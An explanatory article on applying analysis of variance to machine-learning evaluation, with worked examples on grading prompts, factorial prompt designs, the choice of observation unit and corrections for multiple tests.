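# Using analysis of variance to judge whether a design choice in machine-learning evaluation matters

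## What it means for a design choice to matter

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) is a statistical method that splits the variation in a set of measurements among its possible sources. Experimenters use it to judge whether one source, such as a change of treatment, accounts for more variation than chance alone would produce. In machine-learning evaluation, the measurements are test scores. The sources include design choices, which are decisions made in setting up the test, such as how to word a prompt, which model grades the answers, and how many times to repeat the test. Two competent people will often make these choices differently.

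Suppose a team uses one large language model (LLM) to grade the answers of another, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The team has written two grading prompts. The model being graded averages 71 per cent with prompt A and 72 per cent with prompt B. The team must decide whether the choice of prompt matters.

That decision involves two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the extra point is more than chance, so that B would probably come out ahead again if the team repeated the whole comparison. The second is whether one point is large enough to change what anyone does, such as which prompt the team adopts or which of two systems it releases.

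Evaluators often don't check whether a difference could be due to chance or how large it is. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes the dominant practice as reporting a single accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better. When Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the 36 possible pairings, so chance could plausibly explain them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, recommends asking how much better one method is, and under which conditions, before asking whether it is "significantly" better.

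A factor is a design choice that the experimenter varies on purpose, and its levels are the options tried. Here the factor is the grading prompt, with levels A and B. A run is one complete execution of the experiment, and its score is the average over the benchmark's items, which are its individual questions or test cases. The seed is the number that starts the random choices in a run, such as which words a model samples. Two runs with the same prompt but different seeds can therefore give different scores.

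### Six runs and one F ratio

Suppose the team ran each prompt three times, with a new seed each time. Prompt A scored 70, 71 and 72, and prompt B scored 71, 72 and 73. The averages are 71 and 72, and the average of all six runs is 71.5.

The scores vary between groups, because the two prompts have different averages, and within groups, because the three runs of each prompt differ even though only the seed changed. ANOVA measures both kinds of variation with sums of squares. For the between-group sum, each run contributes the squared distance from its prompt's average to the overall average. That distance is half a point for all six runs, so the sum is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. For the within-group sum, each run contributes its squared distance from its own prompt's average. This gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for each prompt, so the sum is 4. The two sums add up to 5.5, which is the total of the six scores'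 squared distances from the overall average, 71.5.

The two sums can't be compared directly yet because they rest on different amounts of information. Degrees of freedom count the distances that can vary freely once the averages are known. If A's average lies half a point below the overall average, B's must lie half a point above it, so the between-group sum has 1 degree of freedom. Within each prompt, the three distances add to zero, so any two determine the third. Each prompt therefore contributes 2 degrees of freedom, and the within-group sum has 4. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square, and the F ratio is the between-group mean square divided by the within-group one.

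| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (between groups) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Residual (within groups) | 4 | 4 | 1 | | |
| Total | 5.5 | 5 | | | |

The residual row holds the variation between runs that no factor in the analysis accounts for. With one factor, this is the variation within groups. Later sections extend the table to several factors.

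The ratio works because both mean squares estimate the noise variance of a single run when the prompts make no difference, as Emory University's *Analysis of Variance (One-way ANOVA)* explains. The first estimate is the average of the two prompts' score variances, which are both 1. The second comes from the prompt averages. An average of three runs has a third of the variance of a single run, so multiplying the variance of the two averages (0.5) by three gives an estimate of 1.5. If the prompts truly differ, that difference tends to inflate the second estimate but not the first. An F near 1 is therefore unremarkable, and a large F is evidence that the averages differ by more than noise.

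The statistician Ronald Fisher developed analysis of variance at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, to compare treatments across plots of unequal soil. Rothamsted Research's *Methods of Field Experimentation* (1926) dates the work to 1919 and explains that greater accuracy was needed because a margin of 5 or 10 per cent could decide whether a farmer made a profit. In *Principles of Plot Experimentation*, Fisher (1932) described an acre of wheat, chosen because it looked uniform and treated the same throughout, whose yield still ranged from about 27 bushels per acre in poorer areas to about 37 in richer ones. A fertiliser tried on a single plot could look good or bad because of the soil, much as a prompt tried in a single run can look good or bad because of the random seed.

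### What the p-value means

The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the observed one if the factor made no difference and the other assumptions of the analysis held. In the example, p is about 0.29. If the team gave both groups of runs the same prompt and repeated the six-run experiment many times, about 29 in every 100 experiments would produce an F of 1.5 or more. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and p is well above that threshold here.

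*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis, not the hypothesis itself. The p-value of 0.29 is therefore not a 29 per cent probability that the prompts are equally good, nor does it leave a 71 per cent probability that B is better, though people often read it in these ways. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that the calculation assumes every part of the statistical model, including honest reporting. If the team had tried twenty prompts and reported only the pair with the most favourable result, a small p-value would mean very little.

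A large p also does not show that the prompts are equivalent. With 1 and 4 degrees of freedom, F must exceed about 7.7 before p drops below 0.05. Given the noise in these runs, the two averages would have to differ by about 2.3 points, so even an observed gap of two points would have counted as "not significant". The 95 per cent confidence interval contains every true difference that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. Here it runs from B being 1.3 points worse than A to B being 3.3 points better, so the experiment has ruled out very little.

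Now suppose the team ran each prompt thirty times and each of the original scores turned up ten times as often. The averages are still 71 and 72, so the gap between the prompts has not changed. The between-group sum grows to 15 and the within-group sum to 40, now on 58 degrees of freedom, so F rises to about 21.8 and p falls below 0.0001. The team is now surer of the gap, and the interval for the gap has shrunk to between 0.6 and 1.4 points. As Wasserstein and Lazar point out, any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough.

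Published evaluations easily reach such sample sizes. *CyclicJudge* (2026) had five judge models score the same responses and used an F test, with response as a second factor, to check whether the judge's identity affected the score. The F ratios ran from about 200 to 1,280, all with p below 0.001. The judges clearly differ, but the F ratio doesn't measure by how many points. Its numerator multiplies the squared gaps between judges' average scores by the number of responses, which was 800 on one of the two benchmarks, so a modest gap can produce a large ratio.

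People trained in statistics can still confuse statistical significance with importance. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret statistical results. In one, 35 per cent of 418 academic psychologists in Spain agreed that a significant result implies an important effect. The opposite mistake, taking a non-significant result to mean "no effect", is also common. Among Australian university students, 39 per cent made it when they saw a test result, against 13 per cent when they saw the result as a confidence interval.

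### Four verdicts

Judging whether a difference is large enough to matter requires a margin, the smallest difference that would change a decision. The team must choose this margin itself, before seeing the data. For example, if prompt B is longer and costs more to run, the team might adopt it only for a gain of at least two points. Any true difference of less than two points in either direction is then negligible for this decision, even if it isn't zero.

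*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) pairs the ordinary test for a difference with an equivalence test, which can establish that a difference is smaller than the margin, and lists four possible outcomes. Each outcome gives a verdict on a design choice, shown here with invented results for the two prompts and a margin of two points. The first three rows assume thirty runs per prompt, and the last is the original experiment, which had three.

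| Verdict | Observed difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different and important | 4 points | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Different but negligible | 1 point | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Shown to be negligible | 0.1 points | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Undecided | 1 point | −1.3 to 3.3 |

The opening case is therefore "undecided", and the remedy is more runs. The last two rows are easy to confuse in practice because neither result is significant, so they look the same in a report that gives only p-values. But in one the data rule out any difference worth acting on, while in the other they rule out hardly anything. Lakens would class an interval from 0.5 to 3 points as different and not equivalent, because it excludes zero but straddles the margin. Such an interval does not yet show that the difference is important, and a cautious team would treat that question as undecided.

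A difference can be statistically significant but negligible in size. *On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing* (2026) compared models that read software logs in sequences of three different lengths. All three pairwise differences in error were significant, but all three effect sizes (measures of how large a difference is) were below 0.1, the conventional threshold for negligible. That threshold isn't based on how anyone uses the parser, so a difference below it could still matter in practice.

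One result in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents that call software tools, is naturally read as *different and important*. Replacing a structured scoring rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, changed agreement by at most 0.6 points. This comparison resembles an F ratio, with the prompts as the groups and the temperature changes roughly standing in for chance variation within them. But the size of the effect changed when another judge graded another model's output, and on hard questions its direction changed too.

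Other studies of prompts have had mixed results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of responses to ten questions under two grading prompts with the same meaning, and the majority preference flipped in 5 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), human annotators checked answers that models had given under twelve different prompt templates and found that correctness barely varied. These results are compatible because the first study varied the prompt that instructs the judge and the second varied the prompt that poses the question, but neither is enough to predict how a team's own two prompts will compare.

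*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the published study closest to the opening case. It varied the prompt, the rating scale and the model across hundreds of judge designs. On sentiment and toxicity ratings, 67 per cent of the 240 designs differed significantly from human raters, but the average deviation was only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Because each comparison used several hundred items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose not to treat significance as a guide to the size of a difference.

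Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second task, marking answers to 600 difficult questions as correct or incorrect, shows that whether a design choice matters also depends on what the team measures. Changing the level of detail in the prompt shifted accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, which was not significant. But the longest prompts made judges much stricter. Leniency, the share of errors in which a judge passed a wrong answer, fell from 81 per cent with the shortest prompt to 52 per cent with the longest. Judges erred on only about 21 of the 600 answers, so the drop amounts to roughly six answers, and the correct labels came partly from the judges' own majority votes. A team that needs only an average score could reasonably ignore this difference, but it might matter to a team that relies on the judge to keep wrong answers out of a training set.

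## Planning the runs: what to vary, what to repeat and what counts as one observation

The two-prompt comparison was inconclusive because three runs per prompt were too few to distinguish a one-point gap from noise. The team could have worked that out before starting. A plan has to specify which factors to vary, how many runs to make in each cell (one combination of levels), and what must change between runs for them to count as separate observations.

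The example from here on is a larger experiment, in which a team is choosing a prompt for a language model that answers benchmark questions. The team has three templates, which word and lay out the question differently. Each template can include either no worked examples or five, a worked example being a sample question shown with its solution. This makes six cells, and the team plans three runs in each, 18 in all. For each run it draws a fresh set of about 2,000 questions at random from a much larger pool, and the score is the percentage that the model answers correctly. If the model's true accuracy is near 70 per cent, chance alone gives such a score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) ≈ 0.010, or about one percentage point.

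The team also writes down its margin now. It is two points again, because five worked examples add to the cost of every prompt and a new template means retesting the software around it. The section on showing that a difference is negligible covers how to justify a margin.

### A full grid or one change at a time

The plan is a full grid, or factorial design, in which every template runs both with and without examples. The common alternative is to pick a baseline, say template 1 without examples, and change one factor at a time. That takes only four cells, but the team would never run template 2 or template 3 with five examples, so it would not find out if the examples helped only with template 3. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, the two factors interact. A one-at-a-time design cannot reveal interactions because it measures each factor's effect at a single level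 of the other.

The grid is also more precise for the same number of runs, because every run is used in both comparisons. Nine runs have examples and nine do not, and the same 18 runs divide into six per template. If the 18 runs were spread over four cells, each side of any comparison would have only four or five. The table gives the standard error of each estimate, the typical size of its chance error, in points.

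| What the team wants to know | Full grid | One change at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of five worked examples | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Difference between two templates | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Whether examples help one template more than another | 1.15 | Not measurable |

The grid's advantage on the first two questions depends on the examples having roughly the same effect under each template. If they help with one template and hurt with another, the average effect describes neither. With a standard error of 1.15, even a two-point interaction would be less than two standard errors from zero, so 18 runs could easily miss it.

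Published evaluations often change one factor at a time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied how scores on mathematics benchmarks depend on temperature and top_p, which restricts the model to the most probable next words, up to a total probability of p. They varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 with top_p at 0.9, then varied top_p in the same steps with temperature at 0.8, covering 21 of the 121 possible pairs. The two settings must interact, because top_p makes no difference at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next word, but changing it at temperature 0.8 moved accuracy by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise setting both to each model's best values, but the best pair may be one they did not run.

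Testing one factor at a time also requires holding the others fixed. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, had six language models answer a psychology survey in the role of a European American, a Mexican or a Chilean. In the original survey of 598 people, the Latin American participants expressed emotion more strongly overall. Three of the models showed the reverse. One follow-up put the Latin American prompts in English instead of Spanish. Another replaced the rating scale with a forced choice between two options, but it also used English throughout. Four models matched the human pattern under the forced choice, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues credit the more explicit framing. But three of those four had already matched it when only the language changed. Running both formats in both languages would have separated the effect of language from the effect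 of format.

Two factors can also rise together because of how a task works. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how the accuracy of language models falls as puzzles need more steps. In their main task, the model rearranges a list by swapping neighbours. Only long lists need many swaps, so this task alone cannot show whether the number of steps or the length of the list lowers accuracy. They therefore added tasks such as simulating a simple machine, in which they varied the number of steps while keeping the machine the same size. Accuracy fell to half at a similar number of steps.

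Each factor added to a full grid multiplies the number of runs. Crossing the running example with three judge models and two temperatures would turn 18 runs into 108. Guo and colleagues had twelve models, five conditions and eight tasks, and ran about 173 of the 480 possible combinations. The gaps limit their conclusions. For example, they tried fine-tuning (further training on worked solutions) on only one small model and one task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger model would have gained more from it.

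### Choosing the levels

Conclusions about a factor apply only to the levels that the team tested. Comparing zero examples with five can show whether five work better than none, but not whether two would work as well. Two levels also can't reveal a peak between them. Adding a third level between them could, but it would require three more cells and nine more runs.

For a numerical setting, the levels should cover the range people use, as long as the system still works across it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised the temperature to see whether the answers would become more varied. At 2.0 most models wrote incoherent text. At 1.5 the open-source models missed the required answer format so often that the analysis would have had to exclude more than 70 per cent of their responses. The researchers used 1.5 for two models and 1.0 for three, and the remaining model could run only at its default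 temperature. Each choice was sensible, but "high temperature" then meant different things for different models, so the experiment cannot show whether the models respond differently to temperature.

### Repeats, blocks and pairs

With one run per cell, noise and interaction can't be told apart, because both appear only as cells that depart from the pattern of the main effects, which are the average differences each factor makes. Repeating the runs in each cell separates the two. In the running example, three runs per cell give 2 degrees of freedom for noise in each cell, or 12 in all.

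The *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body formed by nine countries and the European Union, recommends choosing the number of test items and trials by weighing statistical power against the budget. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a standard approximation. To detect a difference Δ at the 0.05 level with 90 per cent power, when scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, each side of the comparison needs about

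n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs. For the running example, with σ at one point and Δ at two, n is 5.2, so six runs a side will do. The grid provides six per template and nine for each number of examples. The formula is slightly optimistic when runs are few, and showing that a difference is negligible has its own arithmetic. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, faced a σ of 4.4 points. They would have needed about 11 training runs a side to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

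Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a different method to choose 190 repeats per prompt. They collected 300 responses to one prompt, drew pairs of samples of increasing size from them, and looked for the size at which none of 20 tests showed a significant difference between the two samples in a pair. But both samples come from the same pool, so about one test in twenty should be significant at any size, and the method can't be used to determine how many repeats are enough.

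More repeats average noise out, but an experimenter can also keep some noise out of the comparison. Fisher grew competing treatments side by side on the same patch of ground, so that soil differences between patches did not affect the comparison. This is called blocking, and pairing is blocking with two treatments in each block. In evaluation the natural blocks are the questions, since a hard question tends to be hard under every prompt. Suppose two prompts score 70 and 72 per cent on 2,000 questions each. If the questions are different, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points. If the questions are the same, and exactly one of the two prompts succeeds on a tenth of them, it falls to about 0.7. Getting the same precision with different questions would take about four times as many questions per prompt.

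Pairing also removes bias. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first found that their model scored 17.5 points lower when it reasoned in Greek than in English, but the English set had contained easier questions. They then ran the same questions in both conditions, required the same answer language and changed only the language of the reasoning. The gap shrank to 1.4 points, well within noise.

Pairing results requires a record of which answer belongs to which question. Guo and colleagues gave their models the same 5,000 puzzles with and without an instruction to reason at length, but did not link each puzzle's outcomes across the two conditions. They could therefore compare only three run averages per condition. They found that the instruction made a negligible difference, but they call this finding suggestive, pending a paired test.

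Hardware can form blocks too. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computing clusters, its score on a 30-question benchmark varied by up to 8 points. A team that runs template 1 on one cluster and template 2 on another cannot separate the effect of the template from that of the cluster. It should run every cell on each cluster, or assign runs to clusters at random. Matching seeds helps only when a seed fixes the same thing in both conditions, such as the order of the training data. Using the same seed with two different prompts generally produces unrelated text.

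The running example deliberately gives up the benefit of pairing by using different questions in each run, so that the 18 scores are independent, as the ordinary analysis requires. Reusing the questions would make the scores correlated, and the right analysis would then be a mixed model, which treats the questions as a random sample and estimates several sources of noise at once.

### What counts as one observation

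The unit of analysis is what counts as one independent observation in the test. In the running example it is the run, so the analysis will use 18 scores, although the 18 runs contain about 36,000 answers. Treating each answer as an observation would do little harm here, because every question is a fresh draw, but it would miss anything that changes between whole runs, such as an update to the model provider's server.

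In other designs the wrong unit does great harm. Suppose an experimenter takes k independent units, such as plots of wheat, and measures each one m times. The variance of the overall average is

σ_b² / k + σ_w² / (k × m)

where σ_b² is the variance between units and σ_w² is the variance between repeated measurements of one unit. Weighing the wheat from each plot ten times shrinks the second term but not the first. An analysis that counts k × m observations divides both terms by k × m and so understates the noise. This mistake is false replication, or pseudoreplication.

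Repeated calls to one language model are easy to mistake for separate respondents. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave every model 48 prompts (twelve emotions in each of four situations) under each of the three personas. They first analysed the ratings as the human study had, counting each of the 190 repeats as a participant. The F ratios were far larger than in the human study and every interaction was significant, but eta squared, the share of the total variation attributed to a factor, was tiny throughout.

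Part of the explanation is the number of ratings, which was 27,360 per model. With that many, a two-level factor that accounts for only a thousandth of the variation has an F of about 27 in a one-factor analysis. A likely reason for the small eta squared is that most of the variation lay between emotions and situations, for example between pride after a success and pride after a failure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest instead that it came from how little the repeats varied. That is doubtful, because less variation between repeats shrinks the total and so raises the share that a factor accounts for.

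They also argue that near-identical answers turn the repeats into repeated measures of one participant. It matters more that the answers come from one model than that they are alike. A loaded die that almost always lands on six still gives independent rolls, but a thousand rolls describe only that die. Similarly, 190 calls are legitimate observations for a claim about how one model answers one prompt, but the study has only six observations for a claim about language models in general and four for a claim about everyday situations. None of the calls adds a Mexican or Chilean participant. The 598 people differed from one another in ways that the models did not reproduce, and that variation belongs in the denominator of F. Bhattacharyya and colleagues replaced the analysis of variance with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and copes better with bunched ratings. That test also assumes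 independent observations, so the question of what counts as one observation remains.

Effect sizes also depend on what counts as one observation. Guo and colleagues compared models solving puzzles unaided with the same models using an exact solver, in three runs per condition. The gap clearly exceeded 50 points. But Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation, came out above 30 for every model, where researchers usually call 0.8 large. The team had set the temperature to 0, so the three seeds only labelled the runs, which differed only through small amounts of noise from the provider's servers and from graphics chips. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 28.3 to 89.7 per cent with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.2, which gives a d of about 40. Treating each puzzle, rather than each run, as one observation gives a d of about 1.6. Guo and colleagues warn against reading the run-level figure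 as a conventional effect size.

Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) chose the unit more carefully in *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark of models that interpret footage, much of it from fixed cameras. One task is to follow an object through up to 32 frames of video. A model that has lost the object in one frame will probably not have found it again by the next, so errors cluster. Bhat and colleagues therefore resampled the 200 tracked sequences, rather than individual frames, to estimate uncertainty.

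### Which noise to repeat over

Even with the right unit, "run it again" can mean several things. The experimenter can retrain the model, let it generate new answers, draw new questions, or merely send the same request to the server again. Bouthillier and colleagues set out the problem in 2021. By the account of Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, they analysed several sources of variation in machine-learning experiments, including the sampling of data, the random starting values of a model and the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Zhan and colleagues separate two of the sources with the law of total variance:

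Var(score) = E[Var(score | θ)] + Var(E[score | θ])

Here θ is the trained model. The first term is the variation between repeated evaluations of one trained model, averaged over models. The second is the variation between models trained with the same recipe. Repeated evaluations of a single trained model can estimate only the first term.

Results can vary greatly when a method is retrained on a new random sample of data. Zhan and colleagues trained several prediction methods 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes, drawing a new random sample each time. For one method at one size, on data about bicycle hire in Seoul, a single run had a 5.9 per cent chance of landing within 10 per cent of the 50-run average. For some methods the noise peaked at intermediate sizes, so a pilot at one size can mislead a team about the noise at another.

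Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which noise matters most. Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They estimate the uncertainty from using only 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points and call the training noise roughly twice as large, without saying which figures they compare. If ±3.4 is a 95 per cent interval, as such figures usually are, the equivalent interval for retraining is about ±8.6, two and a half times as wide. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

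Bhat and colleagues, by contrast, found that item sampling, meaning which questions happen to be in the test, mattered far more than the random seed. They ran one model three times with different seeds, and the standard deviation of its scores was below 0.5 points on each of five tasks. When they redrew the test items 10,000 times with replacement, the typical 95 per cent interval ranged from ±1.0 point on a task with 3,276 items to ±7.5 points on one with 163.

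Both can be right because the seeds did different work, as the table shows.

| Study | What changed between runs | What stayed fixed | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Starting weights and order of training data | Recipe and questions | Standard deviation of 4.4 points |
| Bhat and colleagues | Seed, with the most probable word always chosen | Trained model and items | Standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points |
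| Guo and colleagues | Server and chip noise only | Trained model and puzzles | Standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.3 points |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Random choice of words | Trained model and questions | 5 to 15 points |

The seed controlled almost no randomness in Bhat and colleagues' study, whereas each seed in the Greek study produced a different model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a large spread because they sampled answers on benchmarks of only 30 and 40 questions, for which they advise at least ten runs. They describe the spread as a standard deviation, but the largest value they report looks more like the gap between the best and worst runs, since the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers cannot exceed about 9 points.

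Benchmark size matters too, because adding questions reduces item-sampling error but not retraining noise. On a test of 163 questions, the Greek study's item-sampling error would have been about ±8.4 instead of ±3.4, roughly equal to its retraining noise. Each of the four studies kept the same questions between runs, so these spreads don't measure how much a score would change on a new test.

Which source of variation to repeat over depends on the decision being made. A team choosing between two released models will use those exact models, so retraining is irrelevant and most of the chance variation comes from the questions. If the team is instead choosing between two training recipes, it will train again, and it learns little from one model per recipe, however many questions it asks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one recipe effect that they trust, a gain of 6.9 points. It is smaller than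 the 7.7-point range across their three retrainings, but they estimated it across 15 separately trained models.

The prompt team is making its choice for one model, which it will not retrain. Each run therefore uses new questions and collects new answers from that same model, so the one point of noise includes variation from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. The result will apply to that model and that pool of questions, so a team that later changes models will have to run the grid again.

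## Calculating the analysis of variance for several factors

Suppose the prompt team has made its 18 runs. The three scores in each cell are one point below the cell's average, the average itself, and one point above it. For example, template 1 without worked examples scored 69, 70 and 71. The averages are as follows.

| Template | No examples | Five examples | Average | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
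| 1 | 70 | 76 | 73 | 6 |
| 2 | 71 | 77 | 74 | 6 |
| 3 | 72 | 75 | 73.5 | 3 |
| All templates | 71 | 76 | 73.5 | 5 |

### Splitting the variation

With two factors, the groups are the cells, and the variation between them splits further into the main effect of the template, the main effect of the examples and the interaction between the two.

We calculate the main effects as before. The three templates average 73, 74 and 73.5, and the overall average is 73.5. Each template average covers six runs, so the sum of squares for templates is 6 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 3. The averages without and with examples each differ from the overall average by 2.5 points and cover nine runs, so the sum of squares for examples is 9 × (6.25 + 6.25) = 112.5.

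The interaction is what the main effects leave unexplained in the cell averages. If the examples helped every template equally, each cell's average would be

template average + examples average − overall average.

For template 1 without examples, this predicts 73 + 71 − 73.5 = 70.5, but the cell averaged 70, half a point less. Templates 1 and 2 both score half a point below the prediction without examples and half a point above it with them. Template 3 scores one point above the prediction without examples and one point below it with them. The six squared gaps add up to 3, and multiplying by the three runs in each cell gives an interaction sum of squares of 9.

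We also calculate the residual sum as before. Each of the six cells contributes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which makes 12. The four sums add up to 136.5, the total sum of squares for all 18 scores.

A factor's degrees of freedom equal its number of levels minus one, so templates have 2 and examples have 1. The interaction has 2 × 1 = 2, the product of the two. The residual has 12, as planned.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p |
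|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Worked examples | 112.5 | 1 | 112.5 | 112.5 | below 0.001 |
| Template × examples | 9 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.035 |
| Residual | 12 | 12 | 1 | | |
| Total | 136.5 | 17 | | | |

The residual mean square is 1, which matches the one point of noise that the team expected. A much larger value would have suggested that something else was changing between runs. Leaving out a factor also inflates the residual. If the team had ignored the examples and compared only the templates, the 112.5 and the 9 would have gone into the residual, and the F for templates would have fallen from 1.5 to 0.17.

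### When one factor's effect depends on another

Reading the table row by row would be a poor basis for a decision. It seems to show that worked examples matter and the template does not, but the five-point main effect of the examples is an average of six-point gains for templates 1 and 2 and a three-point gain for template 3. The 95 per cent interval for template 3's gain runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the team can't yet tell whether that gain exceeds its two-point margin.

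The template row is more seriously misleading. Template 3 scores highest without examples and lowest with them, so averaging over both conditions leaves the three templates within a point of one another. A team that took p = 0.26 to mean that the choice of template doesn't matter might pair template 3 with five examples and score two points below template 2, if the gaps in the table are real.

An interaction changes a decision only when it changes which option is best. Examples helped all three templates, but the best template depends on whether the prompt includes examples. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) reports a large interaction that mostly doesn't change which option is best. Zhou and Chan had language models sort requests among four subsystems. They tested four output formats with three model families, two length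 limits and two delivery methods, running 324 requests through each of the 48 combinations. In the most compact format, the model wrote a short code that local software expanded into a full record. Compared with having the model write out the full record under a generous length limit, this format cut accuracy by 23 points on Gemini, 27 on OpenAI's model and 60 on Llama.

The F ratio for this interaction was 137. On average accuracy, the full record with the generous limit came first or tied for first on all three families, and only the two worst formats changed order between families. Zhou and Chan conclude that no format is best everywhere, which holds only if token use is also considered, because the compact format used less than half as many tokens.

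Interactions also make it unreliable to forecast a combined gain by adding up separate gains. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that fetch documents and pass them to a language model to answer from. The three changes that most improved retrieval on their own would together have raised its quality by 46.6 per cent if their gains had added up, but a system with all three gained 17.2 per cent. Some of the changes seem to overlap. For instance, re-sorting the fetched documents with a second model already does part of the filtering that comes from switching off a step that favours varied results. Across 17 combinations, the actual gain fell short of the sum by 7 to 72 per cent. According to *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of system in law, most evaluators neither test for interactions nor report them.

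One reason is the number of runs required. Levy and colleagues had eight factors with two to five levels each, which makes 30,720 combinations. A model with the overall average, the main effects and all 28 pairwise interactions has 1 + 22 + 209 = 232 parameters, too many to estimate from the 167 runs they completed. A team can instead compare the forecast with the result for the combination it intends to use, which needs only a few runs and answers the practical question.

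### Comparing pairs and correcting for many tests

A significant F for a factor with three or more levels shows that some averages differ, but not which ones. Testing each pair separately to find out raises the chance of a false positive. With five examples, template 2 beat template 3 by 77 to 75, and an ordinary t-test on that gap, using the residual mean square, gives p = 0.031. But this is the widest of three gaps, and the widest gap is the most likely to look significant by chance. With 12 groups there are 66 pairs, and OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* puts the chance of at least one false positive at about 0.70 when all 12 true averages are equal.

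Tukey's test sets the threshold by how far apart the largest and smallest of k averages would fall by chance. When every average covers n runs, two averages differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds

q × √(residual mean square / n)

where q grows with the number of averages. For three averages and 12 residual degrees of freedom, q is 3.77 and the threshold is 2.18 points, so the gap of two points falls short. For all six cells, q is 4.75 and the threshold is 2.74. The smallest gap between a cell with examples and one without is 75 − 72 = 3, so every cell with examples beats every cell without, and no other pair separates. Penn State's *Tukey Test for Pairwise Mean Comparisons* shows how to mark such results with letters. Here the three cells with examples would share an "a" and the other three a "b". A gap of 2.7 points, more than the team's margin, could still sit inside either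 group.

Smith and Cribbie (2017), in *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data*, recommend interaction contrasts, which break an interaction into two-by-two pieces. Unlike comparisons of cells, these contrasts directly test whether the gains differ. The gain for template 1 is three points larger than the gain for template 3 (standard error 1.15, p = 0.023). The contrast between templates 2 and 3 gives the same figures, and templates 1 and 2 have identical gains.

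To apply Holm's correction to these tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The smallest value here is 0.023 and its threshold is 0.05 / 3 = 0.017, so none of the three contrasts is significant. The F test for the interaction gave a p-value of 0.035 because it pooled the evidence from all the templates. The gains are therefore probably unequal, but the test doesn't identify which pair differs.

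That 0.035 also needs correcting, because the analysis of variance table contains three tests. If m tests at the 0.05 level are independent and no factor has any effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m. In *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*, Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015) calculate this chance as 14 per cent for two factors (three tests), about 30 per cent for three (seven tests) and 54 per cent for four (fifteen tests). Of the 819 articles they checked from six psychology journals, nearly half used an analysis with several factors, and about 1 per cent of those made any correction.

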